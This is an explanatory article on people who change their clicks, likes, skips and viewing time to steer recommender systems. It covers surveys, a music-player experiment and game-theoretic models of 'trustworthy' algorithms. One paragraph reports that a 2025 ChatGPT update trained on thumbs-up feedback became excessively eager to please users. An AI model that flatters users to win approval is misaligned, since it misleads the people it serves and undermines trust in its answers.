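# People altering their behavior to steer learning systems that infer preferences from actions

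## Actions that are both choices and signals

Many automated systems infer what people want from what they do. A video app counts the clips a person finishes, an online shop records purchases, and the company behind an AI programming assistant checks whether programmers keep the code the assistant wrote. The system then uses this information to pick the next clip, set the next price or draft the next piece of code. A *learner* is any system that infers preferences from actions and uses the inference to choose what it does next. A *recommender* is a learner that chooses which content or products to show a user.

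People who know that a learner is recording their actions can have two reasons for what they do. Clicking on a video plays it and also gives the learner evidence that will shape their future feed. *Steering* means choosing an action partly for its effect on what a learner will infer. The term is neutral and applies both to someone who presses "like" on a song to hear more of the same singer and to a shopper who leaves a full basket overnight in the hope of a discount.

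### From actions to preferences

Inferring preferences from actions rests on an idea economists call revealed preference. In its simplest version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, option X counts as at least as good as option Y for a person who chose X from a set containing both. The main objection relevant here is that choices can also depend on beliefs. Choosing between two pieces of candy may require only liking one of them, but choosing a university course depends on what the person thinks each course will lead to, so the choice alone does not reveal which course they like. Clicking on a video looks like choosing candy when the user has no theory about how the click will change the feed, and is closer to choosing a course when they do.

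Engineers divide evidence of people's preferences into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is direct input about preferences, such as a star rating or a press of a "Not interested" button. Implicit feedback is ordinary behavior from which a system infers preferences, such as viewing, saving or forwarding. Implicit feedback is more plentiful, because few people bother to rate things, but it is harder to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the examples of an accidental click, a purchase meant as a gift, and an item that a user never touched because it never appeared on the screen. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) reports that earlier work nonetheless treated every recorded interaction as a sign of interest by default, and cites clickbait as one reason this goes wrong.

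Working systems mix choices and signals. The social network X published the code of its feed in 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes the scoring. For each candidate post, the software estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply, repost, click or linger, and how likely they are to mark it "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it. It then adds up these probabilities, giving positive weights to the welcome reactions and negative weights to the others. A user who knows this can influence the feed through more than a dozen kinds of action.

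AI assistants also learn from both explicit and implicit feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company trained an April 2025 update to ChatGPT with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days because the model had become noticeably more eager to please, and said that users' preference for agreeable answers had probably contributed. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, uses something closer to implicit feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into reward signals and releasing a new version of the model as often as every five hours. It reports progress, measured by how often the model's edits stay in the user's code and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up.

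Implicit feedback can be deliberate, even though the label suggests that only explicit feedback is. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media platforms, and 20 of them described ignoring or swiping past posts as a way of informing the recommender. The researchers call this "intentional implicit feedback". A deliberate swipe and an idle one can look the same in the log, so a learning system may not be able to distinguish them.

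Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning counterpart of revealed preference for behavior that runs over many steps, such as a drive across a city. An algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains a person's observed actions, on the assumption that the person acted to maximize some reward over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust also stress that many different reward functions can account for the same behavior, even when no one is steering. Steering adds more possible explanations, because a person may skip a video they like in order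 to change what the system recommends later.

### The exogeneity assumption

Learning systems usually rely on the assumption that people don't plan their actions this way. Under this *exogeneity assumption*, a person's reaction to an item depends on the person and the item, not on the algorithm that chose it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a user who skips a video on YouTube. If exogeneity holds, the user would have skipped it whatever algorithm had recommended it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to the user's taste and recommend accordingly. The assumption also lets a company reuse its records, since reactions collected under the old algorithm should predict reactions under a new one.

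Steering breaks the assumption that actions depend only on preferences. In Cen and colleagues' examples, a Facebook user doesn't click on an interesting post for fear of being shown too many similar ones, and an Uber driver cancels low-paying rides after learning that the algorithm does not penalize cancellations. If the algorithm changed, both would behave differently even though their tastes stayed the same. Noise such as accidental clicks tends to average out as data accumulates, but steering biases the data in a particular direction, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

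### The user's problem

The choice facing a person in front of a learner has two terms:

> value of an action = immediate payoff + expected later payoff, given what the learner will infer from the action

A *naive user* ignores the second term and does whatever is best at the moment. A *strategic user* weighs both.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that shows a user one item in each of *T* rounds. In round *t*, the platform shows item *Z*ₜ, the user responds with behavior *B*ₜ, and the user receives a payoff *U*(*Z*ₜ, *B*ₜ). A naive user picks the *B*ₜ that maximizes the current round's payoff, while a strategic user picks a policy for responding that maximizes the expected total payoff over all *T* rounds. With only one round, the two users behave alike because there is no future to influence.

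The expectation in that sum depends on what the user believes about the algorithm, and that belief may be wrong. Two people with identical tastes can therefore act differently if they believe different things about how the feed works. This dependence on belief also lets researchers test for steering by changing what users believe, keeping the content fixed, and checking whether behavior changes, as it did in the experiment by Cen and colleagues.

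Their paper includes the case of a user who comes across a cat video. In an illustration with invented numbers, watching the video is worth 1 now. The user believes that clicking will fill the next five slots with cat videos, worth only 0.4 each because the user soon tires of them, while skipping will keep a mixed feed worth 0.7 a slot.

| Action | Now | Next five slots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
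| Click | 1 | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Skip | 0 | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 | 3.5 |

A naive user clicks. A strategic user skips a video they like, and the learner records a dislike.

Each later slot is worth 0.3 more in the mixed feed, so the user needs at least four of them to make up for the lost video. With only three, the strategic user would click too. If the user thinks a click will bring on the cat videos only with probability *p*, the expected loss from clicking is 1.5*p*, and skipping is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Clicking would also have been better if the learner responds to the recorded dislike by removing every cat video and that lowers the value of the remaining feed below 0.6 a slot.

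Users may be able to change what the platform infers without giving up any enjoyment. Cen and colleagues point out that a user who believes the platform tracks "likes" but not viewing time can watch the cat video and withhold the "like". With the numbers above, this yields 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, more than either option in the table.

### What decides the effect of steering

Whether steering does harm depends partly on what the learner is designed to maximize. If it maximizes the user's own satisfaction, as in the models of AI assistants known as assistance games, both sides gain when a signal improves the inference. By contrast, when a seller sets personal prices, a buyer who reveals a high willingness to pay may face a higher price, and so has a reason to hide it. Most recommenders fall between these cases because they earn from engagement, which only partly matches what users want. Stanford HAI's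 *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* reports on research into X's feed in which better prediction of behavior took the content further from users' stated values. Even so, Cen and colleagues prove that steering can raise a platform's payoff while its algorithm stays fixed, provided the platform's and users' payoffs are sufficiently aligned.

What a learner infers from an action also depends on whether its model of users allows for steering. Suppose half of all users like cat videos, while the other half dislike them and always skip them. A learner that assumes every cat lover clicks will treat a skip as proof of dislike. If its model instead allows for half of the cat lovers skipping on purpose, then out of 100 users, 50 who dislike the video and 25 who like it will skip, so a skip indicates dislike with probability two-thirds. If all the cat lovers skip, a skip carries no information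 about preference. Platforms can respond by looking for evidence that users are not yet managing, but users may start managing that too. Cen and colleagues describe a hypothetical Facebook that turns from "likes" to the time users spend on each post, after which users find out and start managing their scrolling.

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which compares users or items and recommends to one person what suited similar people. One person's skip can therefore affect a stranger's feed, and strangers' clicks can dilute the signal that person meant to send. One woman whom Li and colleagues interviewed preferred swiping past a post to marking it "Not interested", because she thought that if many people marked it, the post might not reach those who needed it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who go further and distort their ratings for other people's benefit.

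### Equilibrium and commitment

If users and the learner adapt to each other, it is not obvious where the process stops. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own, though the outcome need not be good for anyone.

In the cat video example, suppose the recommender aims to maximize clicks. Suppose also that the user would click on all five later videos if they were cat videos, since 0.4 is still better than nothing, and on four out of five in a mixed feed. The recommender then does best by sending cat videos after a first click, so the user, who foresees this, skips the first video. If most people who skip cat videos dislike them, a mixed feed is the recommender's best response to a skip. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own strategy. The user ends up with 3.5 and the recommender with four clicks.

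Both the user and the recommender would do better if the recommender kept the feed mixed after a click. The user would click and collect 4.5, and the recommender would get five clicks instead of four. But once the user has clicked, the recommender could get a sixth click by switching to cats, so a user who foresees this has no reason to believe a mere promise. *Commitment* is the ability to fix in advance how one will use data and to keep to it even when breaking the promise would be advantageous. It would help both sides here, but the recommender would lose one click from every naive cat lover, who would have clicked anyway and then received five cat videos. With these numbers, committing to everyone would gain the recommender clicks overall only if strategic cat lovers outnumber naive ones.

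Much of the theory assumes that the learner can commit to a rule. In strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, the learner publishes its decision rule and people then respond to it. In the 2023 model by Cen and colleagues, the platform likewise declares its algorithm before the user settles on a way of behaving. However, publishing a rule does not commit the learner to keeping it. A company can release its code and revise it the next month, and users can hardly hold a company to a model that changes every few hours. Cen and colleagues also suppose that the user knows the platform's algorithm perfectly, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

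## What users believe about recommenders and how they act on it

Few users know how a platform's algorithm works, so those who try to influence it act on their own theories. Researchers call these informal explanations of why a technological system behaves as it does *folk theories*. Li and colleagues summarize earlier research in which TikTok users often assumed that recommendations depended on engagement, posting time and hashtags. People revise their theories as they gain experience with a platform or learn new information about it.

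Li and colleagues interviewed a Chinese user who thought that when she marked a post as unwanted, the platform showed her slightly fewer posts like it to test whether she would notice. She concluded that users had to keep marking such posts. Another participant talked loudly about topics they wanted to see, because they suspected that the apps were listening.

Some folk theories concern which interests a recommender links together. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) asked 100 American TikTok users what they would watch to get more sports videos or fewer make-up videos. To get more sports, most chose beard-cutting in one scenario and weight loss in another. To get less make-up, most chose American football in one and weightlifting in the other. More than half explained their choices by what content is traditionally for men or women, and only about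 a tenth by how similar the topics were. One respondent who didn't wear make-up reasoned that they should look at "more masculine things" to stop seeing it. This theory is a crude version of collaborative filtering, in which watching football gets rid of make-up videos because of who else watches football, whether or not the respondent enjoys it.

Most people who take online surveys seem to know that their actions shape their feeds. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 Americans in May 2025 through Prolific, a site that pays people to participate in research. Ninety-two thought their interactions affected their own future recommendations, and 57 thought their interactions affected other people's. But people can believe this without acting on it, and a survey cannot show that the belief causes the action.

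### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues tested the causal link by building a music player and telling people different things about it. They recruited 750 people through an online research panel and excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was more than four standard deviations from the average, which left 657.

Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to any point in it. The researchers had bought 196 popular songs from 16 genres, and the player picked songs from this collection at random for everyone.

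Before the first session, participants read one of two descriptions of the study. Half read that it was testing a music discovery algorithm that would learn their preferences and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that it aimed to learn what music the general population liked. Only the first half therefore had future recommendations to influence.

In the first session, a warm-up, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service like Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, they randomly divided the participants again, this time into three groups. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The last group received no new information. Crossing these three groups with the two descriptions of the study gives a 3-by-2 design.

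The songs had to be random for the comparison to work. On a real platform, someone who presses "like" more often soon gets different songs, and may then press "like" even more because the songs suit them better. If the player had adapted this way, the groups would have heard different music, and the researchers could not have separated its effect from that of the instructions. Since every group heard songs from the same pool, any systematic difference in behavior had to come from what participants had read.

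The table gives the average effects in the second session. The first two columns of results compare participants with those who received no information about the algorithm, and the last compares them with those who did not expect recommendations.

| Outcome | Read that likes matter | Read that listening time matters | Expected recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
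| Skips within five seconds | no clear effect | no clear effect | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | no clear effect | no clear effect | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | no clear effect | no clear effect | about a fifth shorter |
| Variation in listening time across songs | about a fifth smaller (p = 0.06) | about a fifth larger (p = 0.06) | about a quarter smaller |

Participants who read that likes mattered used the like and dislike buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time mattered. Cen and colleagues' abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8. The message about listening time reduced likes and dislikes without mentioning them, which suggests that the uninformed group, behaving as they would on Spotify, already assumed that likes counted.

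The messages also affected whether people used the buttons at all. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, 15 percent of the uninformed participants used them at most once, compared with 4 percent of those who read about likes and 23 percent of those who read about listening time.

Telling people that listening time mattered did not make them listen longer on average. A strategic listener might instead stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, which would make listening times vary more. The results point in that direction, but neither message had a statistically significant effect on variation after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

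People who expected recommendations gave more feedback and moved through the songs faster. Cen and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to train the algorithm, even though it meant spending less time on songs they enjoyed. Most of the extra feedback came from people who would have used the buttons anyway. Among those expecting recommendations, 17 percent used "like" or "dislike" more than 20 times, compared with 6 percent of the others. The share who used them at most once was about the same in both groups.

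The effect was larger among frequent users of music services, who had more to gain from good recommendations. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among frequent users and 1.5 among infrequent users, a statistically significant difference. Age mattered less than the researchers had predicted. Participants under 35 responded with more quick skips than older participants, but the age groups did not differ significantly in other kinds of feedback.

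Cen and colleagues found that telling participants that likes matter had about the same proportional effect whether or not they expected recommendations, although the margin of error allows for a difference of roughly a third in either direction. This fits poorly with the theory that people press "like" to get better recommendations, which predicts a larger effect on those who expect them. The researchers offer two plausible explanations, neither of which was part of the prediction. Participants may have already seen explicit feedback as the best way to influence an algorithm, so those with a reason to influence it gave more of it whatever they were told. People who plan ahead on real platforms may also do so out of habit, even when they expect nothing in return.

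### Were participants trying to please the researchers?

A common worry about such experiments is *experimenter demand*, in which participants may guess what the researchers hope to see and go along with it. For example, a participant who reads that an algorithm uses likes could take this as a request to press "like".

Cen and colleagues reply that expecting recommendations also changed behavior, and that each participant saw only one description of the study, so participants could hardly have guessed what the researchers were comparing. This is only partly convincing, because a participant can think that researchers testing a recommendation algorithm want plenty of feedback without knowing that another group exists. The two descriptions also stated different purposes for the study, so they differed in more than whether participants would receive recommendations.

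Behavior that the instructions never mentioned gives the researchers a better argument. People who read about listening time cut back on likes, which they would not have done if they were simply doing more of whatever the message named. They must have inferred that likes had become less useful. People who expected recommendations also clicked buttons such as "pause" more often, though no instruction mentioned those clicks. Cen and colleagues also cite a significant change in the variation of listening time among those who read about likes, but its p-value is 0.06, so it adds little.

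Finally, they argue that demand effects would not explain why younger and older people responded differently, since both read the same instructions. But people who want to be helpful may try to help in different ways, and only the difference in quick skips was significant.

Demand is therefore unlikely to explain all of the results, but it may explain some. The motive makes little difference to the exogeneity assumption. Songs from the same pool drew nearly twice as many likes and dislikes under one description of the algorithm as under another, so the counts cannot reflect taste alone. The motive matters more for the claim that people were trying to improve their own recommendations, which depends mainly on comparing those who expected recommendations with those who did not. Demand is harder to rule out in that comparison.

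The experiment does not show how people behave on real platforms, which seldom explain what data their algorithms use. Users have to work that out over months, and their theories may differ more than the researchers' three messages did. The experiment also did not test whether steering led to better recommendations.

### How many people say they steer

In the TikTok survey by Haupt and colleagues, nearly 60 percent of respondents said they did something to curate their feeds. About 21 percent described watching the kinds of videos they wanted more of, and 17 percent mentioned explicit feedback such as likes and follows. The researchers ran the survey in December 2022 and January 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They analyzed the 100 complete responses out of 118. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, and more than 80 percent were white.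 Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The 60 percent also includes people whose actions match their tastes, such as someone who likes a cooking video to get more cooking videos. A system that treats that like as a sign of interest will infer the right preference. For a narrower measure of people who hold back, Haupt and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if TikTok offered a private mode that recorded nothing. About 30 percent said they would use the app differently. Nine people would watch more of the content they now avoid because it would clog their feed, and another nine would explore new topics. Ten would watch things they did not want anyone to associate with them, which has more to do with embarrassment or privacy than with recommendations. Fourteen would change nothing because they didn't want to lose personalization.

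The 2025 Prolific survey included more direct questions about intentions. Of the 100 respondents, 68 had interacted with something to see more of it in future, and 62 had avoided interacting with something in order to influence their recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues call their results preliminary because the sample was small.

After their experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47 percent described definite steering, 28 percent did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47 percent figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of steering, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to hear similar ones, and participants answered it after a study on the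 subject.

Together, these surveys make it likely that steering is common among Americans who do paid research tasks online. They cannot show how common it is among users in general or how often a typical user does it.

Self-reports may also miss some steering. Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they had changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. Those who did not report a change still pressed "like" and "dislike" more after reading that likes mattered, and less after reading that listening time mattered. These effects did not differ significantly in size from those among people who reported a change. The researchers suggest that people may steer without consciously acknowledging it.

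### What people do

Some people click "like" on things they do not enjoy. One of Cen and colleagues' participants hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and punk music in general. A TikTok user told Haupt and colleagues that they clicked "like" on animal and comedy videos to change their feed when it became too dark. Such a "like" can accurately reflect what the person wants recommended next, even though it is misleading about the particular song or video.

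Others avoid engaging with things they do enjoy. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked because they did not want a feed full of similar artists. Others ignored content they liked altogether because they feared being shown too much of it.

Some users manage their viewing time in similar ways. One respondent in the TikTok survey sorted videos into "right" and "wrong" categories. They watched the right ones to the end even when they were uninteresting, skipped the wrong ones, and made sure to close the app on a wrong one. A participant in the study by Li and colleagues spent more time viewing content about snowboarding, a new interest, than about badminton, which he already followed. Another participant found that finishing a single long video brought so many related ones that she had to reject several before they tapered off.

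Li and colleagues found tactics less obvious than pressing "like" when they interviewed users of Xiaohongshu, a site for sharing posts and videos, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, between December 2022 and April 2023. Besides swiping past posts, 19 of the 34 participants ran searches to influence their feeds, and 14 deliberately clicked on posts or comments. Twelve stopped using an app or switched to another when their feed became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. One of them got a flood of content about AI after watching a couple of videos about OpenAI. He stayed away for a while and found less of it when he returned. Most participants were between 18 and 25, and the researchers found some of them through other participants, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of tactics than of how common each one is.

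People can also keep an action off their record. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants looked things up in incognito mode, where the browser does not keep them signed in, to avoid affecting their recommendations. Others kept separate accounts, and one had several on YouTube so that links from friends would not influence the main feed. Another was reluctant to let a friend with different musical tastes search for songs on their phone. These tactics let people watch or hear what they like now without affecting their later recommendations, but the learner gets no evidence about a real interest.

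Many of these people want more variety. Of the 34 people Li and colleagues interviewed, 23 tried to make their recommendations more relevant and 18 tried to make them more diverse, while only two mentioned protecting their privacy. To get more variety, they mostly used ordinary actions such as searching and seldom used controls such as "Not interested". Some of Cen and colleagues' participants disliked being "pigeonholed" and said their tastes might change.

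Surveys about news suggest a related motive. In the Reuters Institute's *Attitudes towards algorithms and their impact on news* (2023), 48 percent of respondents across the countries surveyed worried that more personalized news would make them miss important information, and 46 percent worried about missing challenging viewpoints. Some people try to influence which stories they see by following, muting or blocking accounts or changing other settings. Nieman Lab (2023) reports that they mainly want to make the feed more reliable, less toxic or more diverse in its views, rather than more fun.

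Users report mixed results from their tactics. One of Li and colleagues' participants searched for exam centers and then received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious even though she didn't believe in them. Another, who had searched many times for the anime series *Haikyuu!!*, kept seeing its merchandise after she had moved on to a different series, even when she searched for the new one. Others noticed quick changes after a search or a series of swipes. But feeds also change for other reasons, so users who see an improvement can't tell whether their tactic caused it, and folk theories can persist for a long time as a result.

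### Evidence from live platforms

The evidence that people steer recommenders comes from a laboratory-style experiment and from self-reports. No published field study appears to have measured how often users deliberately steer a live recommender. Platforms record users' behavior in detail, but not the reasons for it. Cen and colleagues give the example of a company that introduces a new algorithm and sees more likes. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may like them less and be pressing "like" more often to change them.

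The closest field evidence shows how a recommender responds when something other than stable taste changes users' behavior. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary content moderation campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behavior the campaign induced and changed the mix of content categories in users' feeds. This made the platform more engaging, and the effect outlasted the campaign. The experiment supports one belief behind steering, that a temporary change in behavior can have a lasting effect on a feed, but it provides no evidence that these users were steering, since they were responding to the campaign.

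Attempts to fill the gap by simulating users with language models have had discouraging results so far. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict how that person would respond in 19 new studies, some of them about technology platforms. The correlation between the simulated and real answers averaged only 0.20. The simulated people were also more rational than the real ones, which is a serious flaw for studying how far ahead users plan.

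A platform could run a more direct test by adapting the music-player design. It would tell randomly chosen users different true facts about which actions its recommender uses, and briefly keep their reactions from changing what they see. Any systematic difference in their behavior would then come from their beliefs about the recommender, as in the experiment. Unlike in the experiment, these people would be using their own accounts and would care about their feeds.

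## One user and a platform with too simple a model of people

Steering can help a user even when the platform gains only if users enjoy themselves. The platform may have no accurate way to represent what a user likes, and the user can then get a better feed by behaving like someone whose tastes it can represent. In their 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues analyze this situation as a repeated game between one user and one platform.

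### The game

The platform moves first by announcing an algorithm and a finite set of user models, each of which gives the probability of every possible response to every item. The user, who knows both, then chooses a strategy, a rule for responding to each item. In each round after that, the platform shows an item, the user responds, and both collect a payoff.

After each response, the platform uses Bayes' rule to update the probability it assigns to each model. If μₜ(q̂ᵢ) is the probability of model q̂ᵢ in round *t*, *Z*ₜ is the item and *B*ₜ is the response, then

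> μₜ₊₁(q̂ᵢ) = μₜ(q̂ᵢ) · q̂ᵢ(*B*ₜ | *Z*ₜ) ÷ Σⱼ μₜ(q̂ⱼ) · q̂ⱼ(*B*ₜ | *Z*ₜ)

The rule multiplies each model's old probability by the probability that the model assigned to the user's actual response. It then divides each product by the sum of the products for all models, so the new probabilities add up to one. If a model assigned the response zero probability, the model's own probability becomes zero and stays there.

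A strategic user in this game maximizes their long-run payoff, meaning the average payoff per round once the platform's probabilities have settled. If the probabilities could settle in several ways, the user plans for the worst of them. Early losses don't count, so the platform cannot remove the incentive to steer by waiting before it uses new data. In the cat video example, by contrast, the number of later slots mattered.

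A *misspecified learner* is one whose set of possible user models does not contain the user it faces. Bayes' rule cannot detect this, because it only compares the models in the set. The probabilities tend to settle on whichever model predicts the user's behavior least badly. Cen and colleagues rely on a theorem by the economists Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii that makes this precise. The theorem rules out any model if another one predicts the user's behavior better, whatever the platform is currently showing. The same test is repeated on the remaining models until it rules out no more, and the platform's probabilities end up on the models that are left.

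### A viewer who hides a taste for comedy

Cen and colleagues' main example is a recommender that sorts films into horror and comedy and has three user models. The horror fan clicks on most horror films and no comedies, the comedy fan does the reverse, and the omnivore clicks on most films of both kinds. The recommender occasionally picks a film at random. Otherwise, it recommends each film with probability proportional to its estimate of the chance that the user will click on it. The platform earns 1 for every click. The user gains 1 for clicking on a film they like, loses 1 for clicking on one they dislike, and gets nothing for ignoring a film.

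Suppose the catalog has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and a user likes 60 of the horror films and 10 of the comedies. The recommender picks a film at random 1 percent of the time. If a model classifies the user as someone who watches a genre, it predicts a 60 percent chance of a click on any film in that genre.

A naive viewer clicks on all 70 films they like. Their first click on a comedy rules out the horror fan, and their first click on a horror film rules out the comedy fan. That leaves the omnivore, so the feed becomes half horror and half comedy.

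A strategic viewer ignores every comedy, including the ten they would enjoy. If the three models start out equally likely, a click on a horror film rules out the comedy fan and leaves the horror fan and the omnivore at one-half each. A horror fan always ignores a comedy, while an omnivore ignores it with probability 0.4. One ignored comedy therefore raises the probability that the viewer is a horror fan to 0.71, and a second raises it to 0.86. The feed eventually becomes almost entirely horror.

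| Viewer | Clicks on | Model the platform settles on | Clicks per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | All 70 films they like | Omnivore | 35 |
| Strategic | Only the 60 horror films they like | Horror fan | About 60 |

The viewer loses almost nothing in the long run by giving up the ten comedies, because comedies hardly ever appear by then. The horror-fan model is still wrong about this viewer, but it produces a better feed for them than the omnivore model does.

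Steering helps this viewer because their tastes don't match the platform's categories. A viewer who liked no comedies would get the horror feed just by clicking on what they liked, and one who liked the same share of each category would gain nothing by hiding an interest in either.

### Why the platform gains too

Every click in the table is on a film the viewer likes, so steering raises both sides' payoffs from 0.35 to about 0.60 per recommendation. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting the platform never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one:

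> platform's payoff with a strategic user ≥ strategic user's payoff ≥ naive user's payoff = platform's payoff with a naive user

The platform's score counts every click, while the user's score subtracts clicks on disliked films, so the platform scores at least as high as the user. The strategic user scores at least as high as the naive one, since they could choose to behave naively. The naive user never clicks on a disliked film, so the platform's score with that user equals the user's own.

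This proof requires a click on a liked film to be worth as much to the user as to the platform. The cat video example doesn't meet that condition, because a later cat video is worth only 0.4 to the user but still counts as a full click for the recommender. Steering in this example reduces the recommender's clicks from six to four.

### Data that do not carry over

The platform's gain also depends on keeping its algorithm fixed. Suppose another viewer likes 75 of the 100 horror films and 50 of the 100 comedies. This viewer also does best by ignoring all comedies, and clicks on about 75 of every 100 recommendations. The platform then considers reducing toxic content by giving films labeled toxic a tenth of their usual weight. The labeled films happen to be the 75 horror films the viewer likes and the 50 comedies they dislike.

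In the platform's records, the viewer appears to be a horror fan who clicks on three-quarters of horror films. The new algorithm would still show this person mostly horror, so the platform predicts a very slight fall in clicks. But the viewer would dislike most of the films in that horror feed. They would do better to click only on comedies. The resulting comedy feed would consist mainly of films they like, and they would click on about 91 of every 100 recommendations. If the platform trusted its records, it would reject a change that would benefit both itself and the viewer.

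Collecting more data under the old algorithm would not help, because the viewer would keep ignoring comedies. A trial of the new algorithm would help only if it lasted long enough. Clicks would initially fall to about 23 per 100 while the platform still treated the viewer as a horror fan, and they would recover only after the viewer noticed the change and adapted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* similarly recommends judging platform interventions by long-term, system-level measures, because the recommender itself keeps adapting.

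Cen and colleagues also prove more generally that the platform's prediction can be about as wrong as possible for some user, even if the platform has a model close to every possible way of responding and the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one. The proof constructs a user who is nearly indifferent between two strategies with very different consequences for the platform, so a tiny change in the algorithm changes which one the user chooses. This rules out a guarantee for all users, but it doesn't show how common such users are. But for naive users, the platform can make its prediction error as small as it likes by refining its models, as long as similar estimates of a user lead the new algorithm to similar recommendations.

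### How a richer set of models can lower the platform's payoff

Cen and colleagues show that giving the platform more user models to remedy misspecification can backfire. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a viewer likes 50 of the 100 horror films and one comedy. This time, the horror fan clicks on 99 percent of horror films, and the omnivore clicks on 99 percent of everything.

With the original three models, the viewer ignores the one comedy and clicks on the 50 horror films. The horror-fan model fits badly, since it predicts nearly twice as many horror clicks as the viewer makes. But the omnivore model has the same error and also predicts clicks on comedies, which the viewer ignores. The platform therefore chooses the horror-fan model, and the viewer clicks on about 50 of every 100 recommendations.

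Now the platform adds a model of a casual viewer, who clicks on half the films of each kind. Suppose it shows the user ten horror films and ten comedies, and the user clicks on five of the horror films and nothing else. Under the horror-fan model, the chance of ignoring any given horror film is 1 percent, so the probability of the whole record is about one in ten billion. Under the casual-viewer model, it is about one in a million, or ten thousand times as high. The platform switches to the casual-viewer model and fills half the feed with comedies.

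The viewer could still pass for a horror fan by clicking on about 85 of the 100 horror films, but that would include 35 they dislike, and their net payoff would be 15 per 100 recommendations. Behaving naively in the mixed feed yields 25.5, so the viewer stops steering. The platform's clicks fall from about 50 per 100 to about 25. With a naive viewer, the extra model would not have reduced the platform's clicks, because that viewer gets the mixed feed with or without it.

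In this example, the platform would lose clicks even if the viewer kept behaving as before, because the casual-viewer model leads to a worse feed. In their general proof, Cen and colleagues isolate the effect of the user's reaction by assuming that extra models never hurt the platform while behavior stays fixed. They start with a platform that has only one model and shows a feed the user likes, so the user behaves naively. The platform then adds a model that fits this behavior better but leads to a feed the user likes less. To keep the old feed, the user has to act less naturally, which lowers the platform's payoff. The researchers call their construction contrived but argue that the principle is general: a user may benefit from being misread, and a better-fitting model can take that benefit away.

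Extra models can also help. If the platform had added a model of a viewer who clicks on half of horror films and 1 percent of comedies, our viewer could have behaved naively and received a feed that was about 98 percent horror. But a platform can't easily know in advance which model would match a user's naive behavior, especially when its records come from someone who is steering.

### Turning to a signal that users are not managing

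The hypothetical Facebook that switches from "likes" to viewing time has the same problem that data collected under the old algorithm do not carry over to the new one. While the feed ignores viewing time, users have no reason to change how long they look at posts in order to influence the feed, so viewing time reflects their taste fairly well. Once users learn that viewing time counts, that evidence is no longer reliable.

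The new round of steering may be weaker, because feigning interest in a long video takes more time than pressing a button. But viewing time is ambiguous even when nobody is steering. Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) complained that platforms cannot distinguish videos people watched because they were satisfied from those they watched because they were enraged. If watching in anger brings more of the same content, users have a new reason to steer.

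A platform's use of this signal can change over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* found that the code Twitter published earlier appeared not to predict whether users would linger on a post. X, as Twitter is now called, published code in 2026 that does make this prediction.

### Trustworthy algorithms

Cen and colleagues propose that platforms make steering unnecessary instead of trying to outmaneuver users. They call a platform *κ-trustworthy* for a user (κ is the Greek letter kappa) if it meets two conditions:

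- The user's long-run payoff from the best strategic behavior is no higher than from naive behavior.
- The user's long-run payoff from naive behavior is at least κ.

The minimum payoff matters because a platform could satisfy the other condition by recommending only videos that everyone dislikes. Users would then have no reason to steer or to keep using the platform. Trustworthiness can differ between users. The horror-and-comedy platform is not trustworthy for the viewer who likes ten comedies, whatever the value of κ, because steering raises their payoff from 0.35 to about 0.60. For someone who likes the same 60 horror films and no comedies, it is κ-trustworthy for any κ up to about 0.6.

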